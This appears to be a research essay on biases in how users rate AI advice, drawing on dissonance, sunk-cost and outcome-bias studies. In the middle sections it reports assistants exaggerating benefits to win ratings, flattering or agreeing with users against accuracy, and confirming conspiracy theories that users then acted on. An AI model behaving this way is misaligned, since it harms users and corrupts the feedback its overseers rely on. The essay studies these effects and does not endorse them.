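Suppose people later rate the answers they acted on 1.43 higher than the rest, and 1.13 of this gap comes from selection. A developer who treated the whole gap as bias would overstate the bias almost fivefold. The developer cannot tell from the gap alone how much comes from selection, because the gap would also be 1.43 if nobody rationalized and the variance of quality were 1.38 instead of 1.

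Following the same users over time does not remove the bias, even though each user serves as her own comparison. The ratings of users who acted fall by 0.26, although rationalization raises them by 0.3. These users acted partly because random noise had raised their first impression of the answer, and new noise does not raise their later ratings on average. Without rationalization, their ratings would have fallen by 0.56. Using people who did not act as a control group makes the error larger. Noise had lowered their first impressions on average, so their ratings later rise by 0.56, and the developer would conclude that acting had lowered ratings by 0.83.

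Selection raises the chosen option's relative rating in Brehm's design but lowers the ratings of users who act in this example, because the two groups base their decisions on different things. Brehm's students chose between articles they had first rated similarly, so their choices reflected tastes that those ratings had not measured. The users in the example act on their first impression, including its errors. Real users probably do some of both. The nurse relied partly on Monday's impression and partly on the further questions she asked on Tuesday, so it is hard to say in advance which way selection would move her rating.

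Chen and Risen's control would work in the example. Among users who go on to act, those who gave their second rating just before acting would average 0.56, and those who gave it just after would average 0.86. The example also shows that a fall in ratings need not mean the advice turned out badly, since none of these users has learned anything about results.

### How large the effect is after correction

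Researchers compare effects across studies using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama report that an earlier meta-analysis by Kenworthy and colleagues put the effect of choosing at d = 0.61 across 18 studies. In 2013 Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies that they thought had dealt properly with the selection problem, including two by Chen and Risen, and got d = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42.

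In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. If two groups have bell-shaped scores and differ by d = 0.40, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time.

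Of the three estimates, 0.40 deserves the most weight because it is based on far more corrected studies than the 2013 estimate, and the two intervals overlap. It is about two thirds of the uncorrected 0.61, but the estimates come from different studies, so the difference only roughly indicates how much selection inflated the older results. The corrected studies were also small, averaging about 51 people each. Spreading includes any fall in the rating of the rejected option, so the rating of an answer that a user keeps could rise less than these figures suggest.

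### Choices between lotteries

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect in choices about money and did not find it. To control people's first choices without deceiving them, they gave 720 people in Britain an online task with eight target lotteries, such as a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Each target first appeared beside a lottery that was plainly better or worse, for example one with the same odds but a top prize 20 pence lower. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either worse alternatives, so that they would choose the targets, or better ones, so that they would reject them.

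Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor worse. The researchers paid out one of each person's sixteen choices. If choosing a lottery makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the targets earlier should have picked them more often this time. They picked the targets 6.05 times out of eight on average, against 6.02 for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group that had not seen them before. The researchers detected no effect even in the four pairs with the hardest trade-offs.

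The main comparison covered 586 people, because the researchers excluded anyone who had picked a plainly worse lottery. This was slightly below the 650 they had calculated they needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, but the two averages are almost identical.

Nobody gave anything up in the first stage, unlike in a close free choice. Someone who takes the better-paying lottery has no lost advantages to explain away, so dissonance theory gives little reason to expect a change in preference. Bem's theory applies poorly too, because a person who can see the odds and prizes has little need to infer her tastes from what she did. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect may require a trade-off. They measured later choices, and a slight change in liking might alter a rating but not a choice.

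Their result is most relevant to a user who picks working code over code that crashes. She has little to rationalize, and her choice probably won't inflate her later rating. The nurse had to choose between a new job and the one she had, each with its own attractions. The experiment did not test decisions like hers.

### Essays in favour of higher fees

Selection is less of a problem in induced-compliance experiments, such as Festinger and Carlsmith's with the dull task. Nearly everyone does what the experimenter asks, so agreeing reveals little about their tastes. These experiments were among the main reasons for thinking that people rationalize more when they act freely, but in the largest test so far, acting freely made no difference.

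Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with ten students in each group. In most laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. Two groups then spent up to five minutes writing arguments for the increase. The experimenter told one group to begin, but reminded the other that taking part was voluntary and asked for their agreement. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to examine.

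Students who received the reminder before arguing for the fee rise felt freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for students whom the experimenter had told to begin. But the two groups had almost the same opinion of the fee rise, at 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9 (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04), which is consistent with only a tiny effect of freedom. Students who had written about other policies were less favourable, at 2.14, a difference of d = 0.26 from those who had freely argued for the rise. Writing the arguments apparently changed students' minds a little whether or not they felt free to refuse. They may have been reducing dissonance, or they may have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

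*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) presents the replication team's reply to objections published by several psychologists. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice group still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible enough to change their minds. The team replied that low-choice groups in nine earlier experiments had reported feeling even more freedom, and that the researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory.

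Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer shifted further towards it. The replicators noted that this is only a correlation. Students who strongly objected to higher fees may have felt less free when arguing for them and also been harder to persuade.

Other objections concerned pandemic precautions, the length of the essays and a short warm-up task. The replicators answered that if a warm-up task can remove the effect, the effect should rarely appear in everyday life, where people are almost always doing something else beforehand. They also examined about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43) would take about 86 people per group.

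Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones's objection about the low-choice group is the most serious, because it means that nobody compared free students with students who felt they had no choice at all. Still, the reminder raised perceived freedom by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and opinions did not shift with it. The replicators claim only to have cast doubt on one standard way of testing dissonance theory, not to have disproved the theory.

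This experiment also differs from a close free choice, in which people choose between two attractive options and then rate them. The students decided whether to argue for a policy they disliked, and then rated that policy. The closest case with an AI assistant is an employee who must defend the assistant's plan to colleagues despite her doubts. Arguing for the plan may make her like it somewhat more, and the experiment suggests that this could happen even if her manager gave her no choice.

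### How much of the first view survives

Choosing an option probably does make people like it more relative to the one they rejected, but by less than Brehm's method suggested. Selection cannot explain the results of blind choices or the card trick with faces. The corrected estimate of d = 0.40 also points to a real effect when people choose freely between things they like.

The claims about when the effect is largest are now less well supported. Selection alone can make close choices appear to cause more rationalization than easy ones, so Brehm's comparison is poor evidence that difficulty increases rationalization. The multilab result weakens the prediction that a freelancer who chose to send a draft will rate it higher than an employee who had to. Gilbert and Ebert's finding about reversibility is better supported, because students did not choose whether they could swap their photographs.

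None of these experiments measured how people rate advice after taking it, so 0.40 cannot be converted into star or thumbs ratings. In ordinary product data, selection probably causes most of the ratings gap between answers users acted on and the rest. Psychologists deliberately offered people options they had rated almost equally, whereas users of an assistant see answers that range from excellent to useless and mostly act on the ones they think are good.

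## The view that ratings are inflated before users act and corrected by results

On the rationalization view, the nurse rates the advice higher because she has acted on it. On a rival view, her rating is inflated before she acts. On Monday evening she cannot check whether the new hospital lets staff choose their shifts, so she rates how good the advice sounds. An assistant that calls her a strong candidate and promises flexible rosters will sound better than one that admits it doesn't know. Three months into the job, she has worked the hospital's rosters and can take them into account when she rates the advice.

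The two views have opposite implications for when a developer should ask for ratings. If optimism inflates ratings, the developer should wait until users know the results. But if commitment inflates them, waiting gives users time to sign contracts, tell their friends and build more work on the answer, so a late rating could be less accurate than an early one.

Suppose the rosters turn out to be fixed. If results correct ratings, the nurse will now lower her rating of the advice, but if she rationalizes, she may decide that fixed shifts help her sleep and leave the rating unchanged. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who followed an answer and then learned that it was wrong.

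### Rating a prediction

Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) set out this view mathematically in *RLHS*. They start from the idea that the value of advice often depends on what happens after the user acts on it. Someone who rates an answer at the end of a conversation has to predict what will happen, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones, which the researchers call positive illusion.

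They also work out how much a rating can still miss if the user waits. Suppose that each month's satisfaction lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that each month counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. If someone compares two pieces of advice after $n$ months of results, the months still to come can change the difference between them by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

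With $\gamma = 0.9$, this maximum error is still 73% of its initial size after three months, 28% after a year and 8% after two years. By this measure, three months is early to ask the nurse, although waiting a day may be enough for someone who asked which television to buy.

This view assumes that users' reports of their experience contain random errors but no bias towards their own decisions. If users rationalize, collecting ratings later reduces the error from judging advice before seeing its results, but may increase the bias from justifying their decision. If a rating holds steady for a year, the advice may have been as good as it sounded, or disappointment with the results may have lowered the rating as much as commitment to the decision raised it.

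### Approval before anyone acts

Two experiments from 2026 show how far approval can vary for reasons unrelated to commitment. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of an assistant from GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first and disagree where appropriate, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth, the default, got no such instructions. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

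Each of 200 people then used one of these versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default one. Trust was also lower with the accuracy-first version, at 3.73 against 4.26. Nobody had bought, sent or signed anything, so commitment to an action cannot explain these differences.

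The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already sided with users 72% to 80% of the time in tests of agreement. Extra flattery may add little once an assistant is fairly agreeable. The instructions changed how often the assistant disagreed and how warmly it spoke, so Naveed and Fain cannot say which change people disliked. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their final drafts were of similar quality whichever version they used, including the one that got lower ratings in the policy discussions.

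Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a wide gap in approval in a study where people made a decision about real money. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

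People rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice 0.89 standard deviations above that of the human advice, and its trustworthiness 0.92 above. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount between any of the groups. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. When the advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested about £37 and the humans about £36.

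Both advice groups faced the same decision, so having to decide cannot explain why one group liked its advice so much more. The gap between their ratings is about twice the corrected estimate of 0.40 for the effect of choosing, though the experiments measured different things. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, but it also wrote eight times as many words and more often gave facts and reasons, so its higher ratings may have been partly deserved.

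### Shoppers who find out what they bought

To test whether results bring ratings down, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks, such as buying a television with 8K resolution. Participants could see the products but had to ask a chatbot about their features. At each step they could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make their decision. The researchers had generated the chatbot's replies in advance.

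She then bought one of the products or none, and rated her satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers next told buyers whether the product met the requirement, but gave non-buyers no new information. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

Half of the participants used a conventional model, trained on judgements made before any results. The others used a model trained on judgements made after simulated results. In both cases, another AI model made the judgements in place of users.

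| | Conventional model | Model trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The value of the decision was 0 for a customer who bought nothing and −1 for one whose product lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The conventional model's customers averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

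This barely showed in the first ratings, which were nearly the same for both models and, for the conventional model, had no detectable relationship with how good the person's decision was. Asking twice does not by itself explain the later fall of 1.09 points, because the other group also rated twice and its average barely moved. The fall also did not come from following only users who act, a selection effect that misleads developers, because buyers and non-buyers alike gave both ratings.

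This is good evidence that people don't always defend what they have chosen. Many readily turned against the assistant a minute or two after buying a product it had recommended. But the study made this unusually easy, so it is a weaker test of rationalization than it first appears.

Users gave the "immediate" rating after the purchase decision, which puts it on Tuesday or later in the nurse's timeline. The 3.74 could therefore be inflated by having just chosen as well as by the chatbot's claims, and nobody can separate the two effects without a rating from before the decision. If choosing did raise the rating, the bad news lowered it by more.

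The researchers also assigned the requirement. Festinger's unhappy chooser plays down the flaws of what she chose, and a real buyer who ended up without 8K could decide that the picture looks fine anyway. A participant told to get 8K could hardly decide that it didn't matter. Participants saw a clear result immediately, spent none of their own money, and finished the whole task in about five minutes. The nurse's new job, by contrast, will probably be better than the old one in some ways and worse in others, and she cannot return it as she could a purchase.

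Liang and colleagues have shown that a clear failure can correct an inflated rating when the user has little to lose by admitting it. We can't tell from their experiment what happens when the result is mixed or the user's commitment gives them a lot to lose.

### Thumbs on conversations with Claude

Evidence from real users is less clear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used Claude models to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that a user sends unchanged.

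Users gave a thumbs-up more often in flagged conversations than in the data as a whole, whether the flag concerned beliefs, moral judgements or actions. This fits the view that ratings are inflated early, because most of these users had not yet shown any sign of harm.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which users seemed to have been harmed. The thumbs-up rate was still above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had acted against their own values. This difference might seem to suggest that people approve of bad advice until they act on it, and that the results then correct their judgment.

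That conclusion is partly circular. The classifier often identified an action as a mistake because the user expressed regret, and users who express regret can be expected to give low ratings. Some wrote that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings the same way.

The regretful users would not include people who sent a message drafted by Claude and were pleased with the result, or people who regretted sending it but never came back to say so. A fairer comparison would include everyone who sent such a message, however it turned out.

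In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found users who had accepted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Some acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Some lost money or damaged their relationships as a result, but most went on believing the theories.

So high and low ratings in these data seem to differ by whether users came to see their action as a mistake, not by whether they acted. All three views can explain why some users did not see a mistake. A person who has ended a relationship over a belief has a strong reason to keep believing it. The most convinced users may also have been the most likely both to act and to click thumbs-up. Bad results cannot correct a rating if the user blames them on the conspiracy rather than on the advice.

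A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, so it is also unclear whether the user gave it before or after acting. Someone might approve of a draft, send it, regret sending it and complain, all in the same chat.

### What followers of advice report later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, followed people for longer. In it, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

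At that point, people who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. Rationalization would produce such a gap, but the wording of the question alone could create part of it. Users were asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", which is about their mood and not the quality of the answer. Someone who followed no advice can hardly agree that the advice she followed helped.

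Selection probably explains more of the one-point gap than people defending their decisions does. People chose whether to follow the advice, and those who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow it were much more likely to report having done so. The gap was also the same size among people who had talked about hobbies. If defending a serious decision were the main cause, the gap might be larger for careers and relationships. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may be more inclined to report both following advice and feeling better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it.

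Their measures of well-being show little sign that the advice itself helped. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups were about the same. A user who sees so little effect has little reason to raise or lower her opinion of an answer.

In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no such link. If flattery does make people act, they will be acting on answers whose ratings were already inflated.

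Ratings can also rise with time alone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Between the first and last day, people's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence each rose by roughly half a standard deviation, and people became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them.

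If experience mostly exposed inflated advice, these ratings should have fallen. But five days is a short time to repair a strained friendship, and the topic changed daily. About one in ten participants did not finish, and they may have been the ones who liked the assistant least. The study is better evidence that people warm to an assistant as they use it. A developer who compares the nurse's rating on Monday with her rating three months later would need to allow for this, because by then she may have used the assistant for dozens of other things.

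These experiments all randomized features of the assistant or adviser, such as its manner or what it knew, but not whether people acted on an answer before rating it. A direct test would give everyone the same answer, have a random half act on it, and ask both halves to rate it before any results arrived. If those who had acted gave higher ratings, selection could not explain the difference, and results could not yet have corrected it. Asking for ratings again after the results would show how much of the inflation remained.

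### Good advice and bad luck

Results can also push a rating in the wrong direction. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when nobody could have known the result in advance. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 using descriptions of medical decisions. People thought less of a doctor's decision to operate when they read that the patient had died, although the risks known beforehand were the same.

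Suppose one piece of advice works for 80% of the people who take it and another works for 60%. Users give five stars if the advice works and two if it doesn't. The better advice then averages 4.4 stars and the worse 3.8, so a developer with thousands of ratings will rank them correctly.

Individual comparisons are much less reliable. If he picks one follower of each piece of advice at random, the better advice gets the higher rating 32% of the time, the worse advice gets it 12% of the time, and the rest are ties. When the ratings differ, the worse advice has the higher one 27% of the time. If a recession hits everyone who changed jobs that spring, averaging even thousands of ratings will not remove the effect of that bad luck.

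Hindsight ratings can also favour reckless advice when disasters are rare. Suppose one house in a hundred floods, and an assistant tells homeowners to skip flood insurance. Ninety-nine save the premium and give five stars, and the one whose house floods gives one star, for an average of 4.96. Another assistant tells homeowners to buy the insurance. Ninety-nine feel they paid for nothing and give four stars, and the one who claims gives five, for an average of 4.01. The first assistant scores higher because the homeowner whose house flooded can lower her rating by only four stars, however much she lost.

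Outcome bias also makes rationalization harder to detect. If the nurse's ward closes for reasons unrelated to the advice, outcome bias lowers her rating while rationalization may keep it from falling as far. A three-star rating could mean that she fairly judged the advice to be mediocre, or that the advice was excellent and the two biases together led her to give it three stars.

Many answers never lead to a result that the user can judge them by. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing didn't find out whether a television would have suited them, so a chatbot could have talked them out of a suitable one without getting a lower rating. If the nurse turns down the job, she won't find out what the rosters were like. Waiting for results will therefore expose overly optimistic advice more often than overly cautious advice.

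## Whether effort already spent raises the rating

Users often work on an answer before they act on it. Before rating an assistant's code, a programmer may spend an afternoon getting it to run, sending twenty prompts, pasting in error messages and rewriting parts by hand. Effort justification could make her like the code more, and the sunk cost effect could keep her building on it when starting again would be better. She might also value it more because she helped to make it, which psychologists call the IKEA effect.

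People finish projects they have grown to hate because they have already put so much work into them. Effort already spent can likewise keep a user working with an AI's code without improving her opinion of it, so it may affect what she does with the code but not how she rates it.

### An embarrassing test, a theatre season and a storage box

In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Some joined without a test. Others first had to read aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to show they could discuss the subject without embarrassment. The mild test used words such as "prostitute", while the severe test used obscene words and two explicit passages from novels. Every woman then listened to what she believed was her new group, but was a deliberately dull recording about sexual behaviour in animals. Women who had taken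 the severe test gave the discussion an average total of 97.6 across several rating scales, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after no test.

In 1966, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks instead to check whether the group seemed pleasant only because people were relieved that the test was over. Severe shocks raised ratings of the group only when people had to take them to join, so relief is not a good explanation. But in a 2001 study of real initiations, Lodewijkx and Syroit reported evidence against the claim that harsher ones make people like a group more.

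Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether past spending changes what people do. They randomly charged season-ticket buyers at Ohio University's theatre either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8 for the same plays. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

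This famous result is fairly fragile. After leaving out couples, Arkes and Blumer had only 54 ticket holders. The discount had no significant effect over the whole season, and the differences in the first half were significant only in one-tailed tests.

Their questionnaires produced a much bigger difference. Students imagined running a company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money. Only 10 of 60 students would spend $1 million on such a plane when an employee suggested it and the company had not yet started.

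Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially, the closest they came to collecting a rating. Students who had already invested put the chance at 41 out of 100 on average, and the others put it at 34. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to invest or followed from their decision to do so. Some of the optimism may also be reasonable, since a nearly finished plane has fewer ways left to fail.

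In *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012), 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one that was already built. Everyone then bid on the box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so people had a reason to bid what they thought it was worth. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48. On a seven-point scale, builders rated their liking for the box at 3.81 and non-builders at 2.50. Even the builders' average was just below the midpoint, so the work had only reduced their dislike of the box.

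In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces. People bid $0.27 for origami by experienced folders. When the researchers asked 14 more students to guess what others would bid for their cranes, the guesses were about as high as the students' own bids. The students seem to have thought their cranes were good, not just felt attached to them.

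Whether the effort succeeded also mattered. People who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but the difference was no longer significant among people who built a set and then took it apart. The effect also disappeared when people failed to finish. If the same holds for AI, writing twenty prompts should not raise a user's rating of the code if it still doesn't work.

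All three founding experiments kept the item being judged the same. The women's embarrassment could not improve the recording, and the students could not customise the box. A programmer's prompts do change the code, so if she rates it more highly after twenty prompts, the code may be better. Norton and colleagues cite work on self-designed T-shirts and watches in which people paid extra even after researchers allowed for how well the design suited them, so improvement may not fully explain the higher rating.

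### When work lowers the value

People also dislike effort. If two rewards are equally good, people and other animals usually choose the one that takes less work, and they value a reward less when they have to work harder for it. Researchers call this effort discounting.

Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, propose three ways to reconcile this with effort justification. People may feel good about an outcome and wrongly credit the effort. They may want the largest reward and put up with the effort it takes. Or a mixture of liking and disliking effort may help them avoid doing too little or too much. Misplaced credit would explain the Lego result well, because only people who finished had a success to feel good about. It also suggests that the programmer might click thumbs-up when her code finally runs because she is relieved, rather than to justify the afternoon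 she spent on it.

Whether the effort is still to come or already done may explain much of the conflict. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, asked 91 people to choose repeatedly between cash and a mug worth about $4. Some people would have to climb 45 to 270 steps to get the mug, while others were told they had already earned it by making the climb. When the effort and the mug were real, more steps lowered the mug's value for people who still had to climb and raised it for people who had finished.

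The design is limited because everyone in the real version climbed the same 270 steps on a machine before hearing about the mug. The researchers varied how much work people thought getting the mug had taken, but not how much work they had done.

Participants also differed from one another, and for some of them a little effort raised the mug's value while a lot lowered it. Marcowski and colleagues describe this with a formula:

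$$v = x\left[1 + \omega\,\delta_1 E^{\gamma_1} - (1-\omega)\,\delta_2 E^{\gamma_2}\right]$$

Here $x$ is what the thing would be worth with no effort, and $E$ is the effort. One term adds value and the other subtracts it. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between them, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set their strengths, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how quickly they grow.

For an assistant, $E$ could be the number of prompts. Suppose the code would be worth 100 to her with no effort. With invented values of $\omega = 0.5$, $\delta_1 = 0.4$, $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, $\delta_2 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, it is worth 115 after one prompt, 120 after four, 100 after sixteen and 89 after twenty. A developer who compared only one prompt with sixteen would miss that her opinion of the code had risen in between.

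Control may matter as well. In *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024), Eddie Harmon-Jones's group varied how much effort people made and how much control they felt they had over the reward. They measured reward positivity, an electrical brain response used as a sign of how much someone values a reward. High effort increased this response when people felt in control and reduced it when they did not. The study didn't measure ratings, but a similar effect is plausible for AI feedback. Writing twenty prompts may raise a user's rating if each one improves the code, but lower it if the assistant keeps fixing one bug and introducing another.

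### Prompting, revising and editing

Studies of AI use have mostly measured psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), 29 people wrote prompts for short stories. The interface made short prompts harder to submit, for example by requiring people to move a slider up and down repeatedly. With this added difficulty, people wrote longer prompts, put in more mental effort and felt more ownership of the stories.

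Longer prompts also tend to contain more of the plot, so people may feel more ownership of a story because they contributed more of it. In earlier experiments with minimum prompt lengths, feelings of ownership rose with length but levelled off at very high minimums. Writers can also feel ownership of a story they think is bad.

An online experiment in Germany came closer to measuring ratings. Its 174 participants valued AI-generated images more when more human effort had gone into creating them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who wrote with an AI model were almost always unhappy with its first drafts. Many then made only small edits, yet ended up satisfied and felt the work was theirs. They may have been justifying their effort, but small edits take little effort, and the edits may have fixed what they disliked.

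Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence in *Vibe Interventions*, because they randomly assigned who could revise. They had Claude Sonnet 5 build apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their screens. Of 240 people who received one, half could ask for up to three revisions. Compared directly with people who got the same kind of app but could not revise it, they showed no detectable difference on any of eleven outcomes, including satisfaction and ownership.

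The experiment had 60 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as 0.40 standard deviations, the corrected estimate for the effect of choosing. Ahmed and colleagues also paid more to people who could revise, because their sessions took longer. Under dissonance theory, the extra pay would leave these people with less to justify.

Among the 120 people who could revise, those who revised more gave lower ratings. Satisfaction averaged 5.00 out of 7 after one revision, 4.81 after two and 3.72 after three. Average ownership ratings also fell, from 3.49 out of 5 to 3.08 and then 2.57. But people chose how often to revise, so the ratings may be lower because people with a poor first app had more reason to ask for another. Ahmed and colleagues favour this explanation because people who revised more felt no less in control, even though they thought the app was less useful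 and suited them less well.

Revising may have made some apps worse, since each revision rebuilt the whole app and could remove something the user liked. One participant preferred the second version to the final one. Between 10% and 15% of people who could revise complained about failed revisions or the work of revising.

Ownership was highest among people who could not revise the app but whose stated interests the model had used. Everyone had answered the same questions about their interests, so this group had done no extra work. Apparently, a user can feel that an answer is hers because she recognises herself in it.

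### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked people's beliefs about AI's help against measurements. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

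The programmers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a cut of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Most of the programmers' optimism came before they had any effort to justify, and their estimate of the time saved fell slightly after the work. Economists and machine learning researchers who had done none of the tasks were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The programmers had spent hours prompting and correcting the assistant, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Justifying that effort could have kept their estimate from falling further, but the trial had no way to show this.

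Several other causes fit equally well. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken her without it. Some programmers said that using AI was less tiring, so the time may have felt shorter, which is almost the opposite of effort justification. The programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take when they could use AI, and may have mistaken the extra output for speed. Becker and colleagues asked them about time saved, so even if self-justification fully explained their answers, the study would not show how they would have rated the AI's answers.

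The measured slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A reanalysis of the results, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to the programmers' expectations. It estimated a 12% speedup on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

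In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. METR suspects its staff had corrected for the earlier gap between belief and measurement, although they may also have overcorrected or done different work.

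### The same code after one prompt or twenty

Suppose two programmers, Ben and Ana, get identical working code for the same task, Ben from his first prompt and Ana from her twentieth. The explanations predict different ratings from Ana, and some of those predictions depend on whether she is rating the code or the assistant.

| Explanation | Ana's view of the code, compared with Ben's | Ana's view of the assistant, compared with Ben's |
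|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | Higher, if she felt free to give up | Higher only if her approval extends to it |
| Sunk cost | Perhaps more hopeful, and slower to discard it | No clear difference, but slower to switch |
| IKEA effect | Higher, because she helped to make it | Possibly lower, if she takes the credit |
| Annoyance | The same or lower | Lower |
| Fair judgement | The same | Lower, because nineteen answers fell short |

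The table leaves out effort discounting because that effect concerns future work. It predicts that Ana will be less willing to start her next task with this assistant, whatever she thinks of the code.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the whole conversation would combine Ana's opinion of the code with her opinion of the assistant. She could love the code and still click thumbs-down, and a developer would be wrong to correct her rating upwards, because an assistant that needs twenty prompts is worse than one that needs a single prompt. She could also give the same rating as Ben because her pride in the code and her irritation with the assistant cancelled out.

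In ordinary product data, ratings will probably fall as the number of prompts rises, because long sessions are annoying and often start with poor answers or hard tasks. Ahmed and colleagues saw this decline, but it does not rule out effort justification. To detect effort justification, a researcher would have to randomly assign how many prompts people needed before they received the same code, and none of these studies did.

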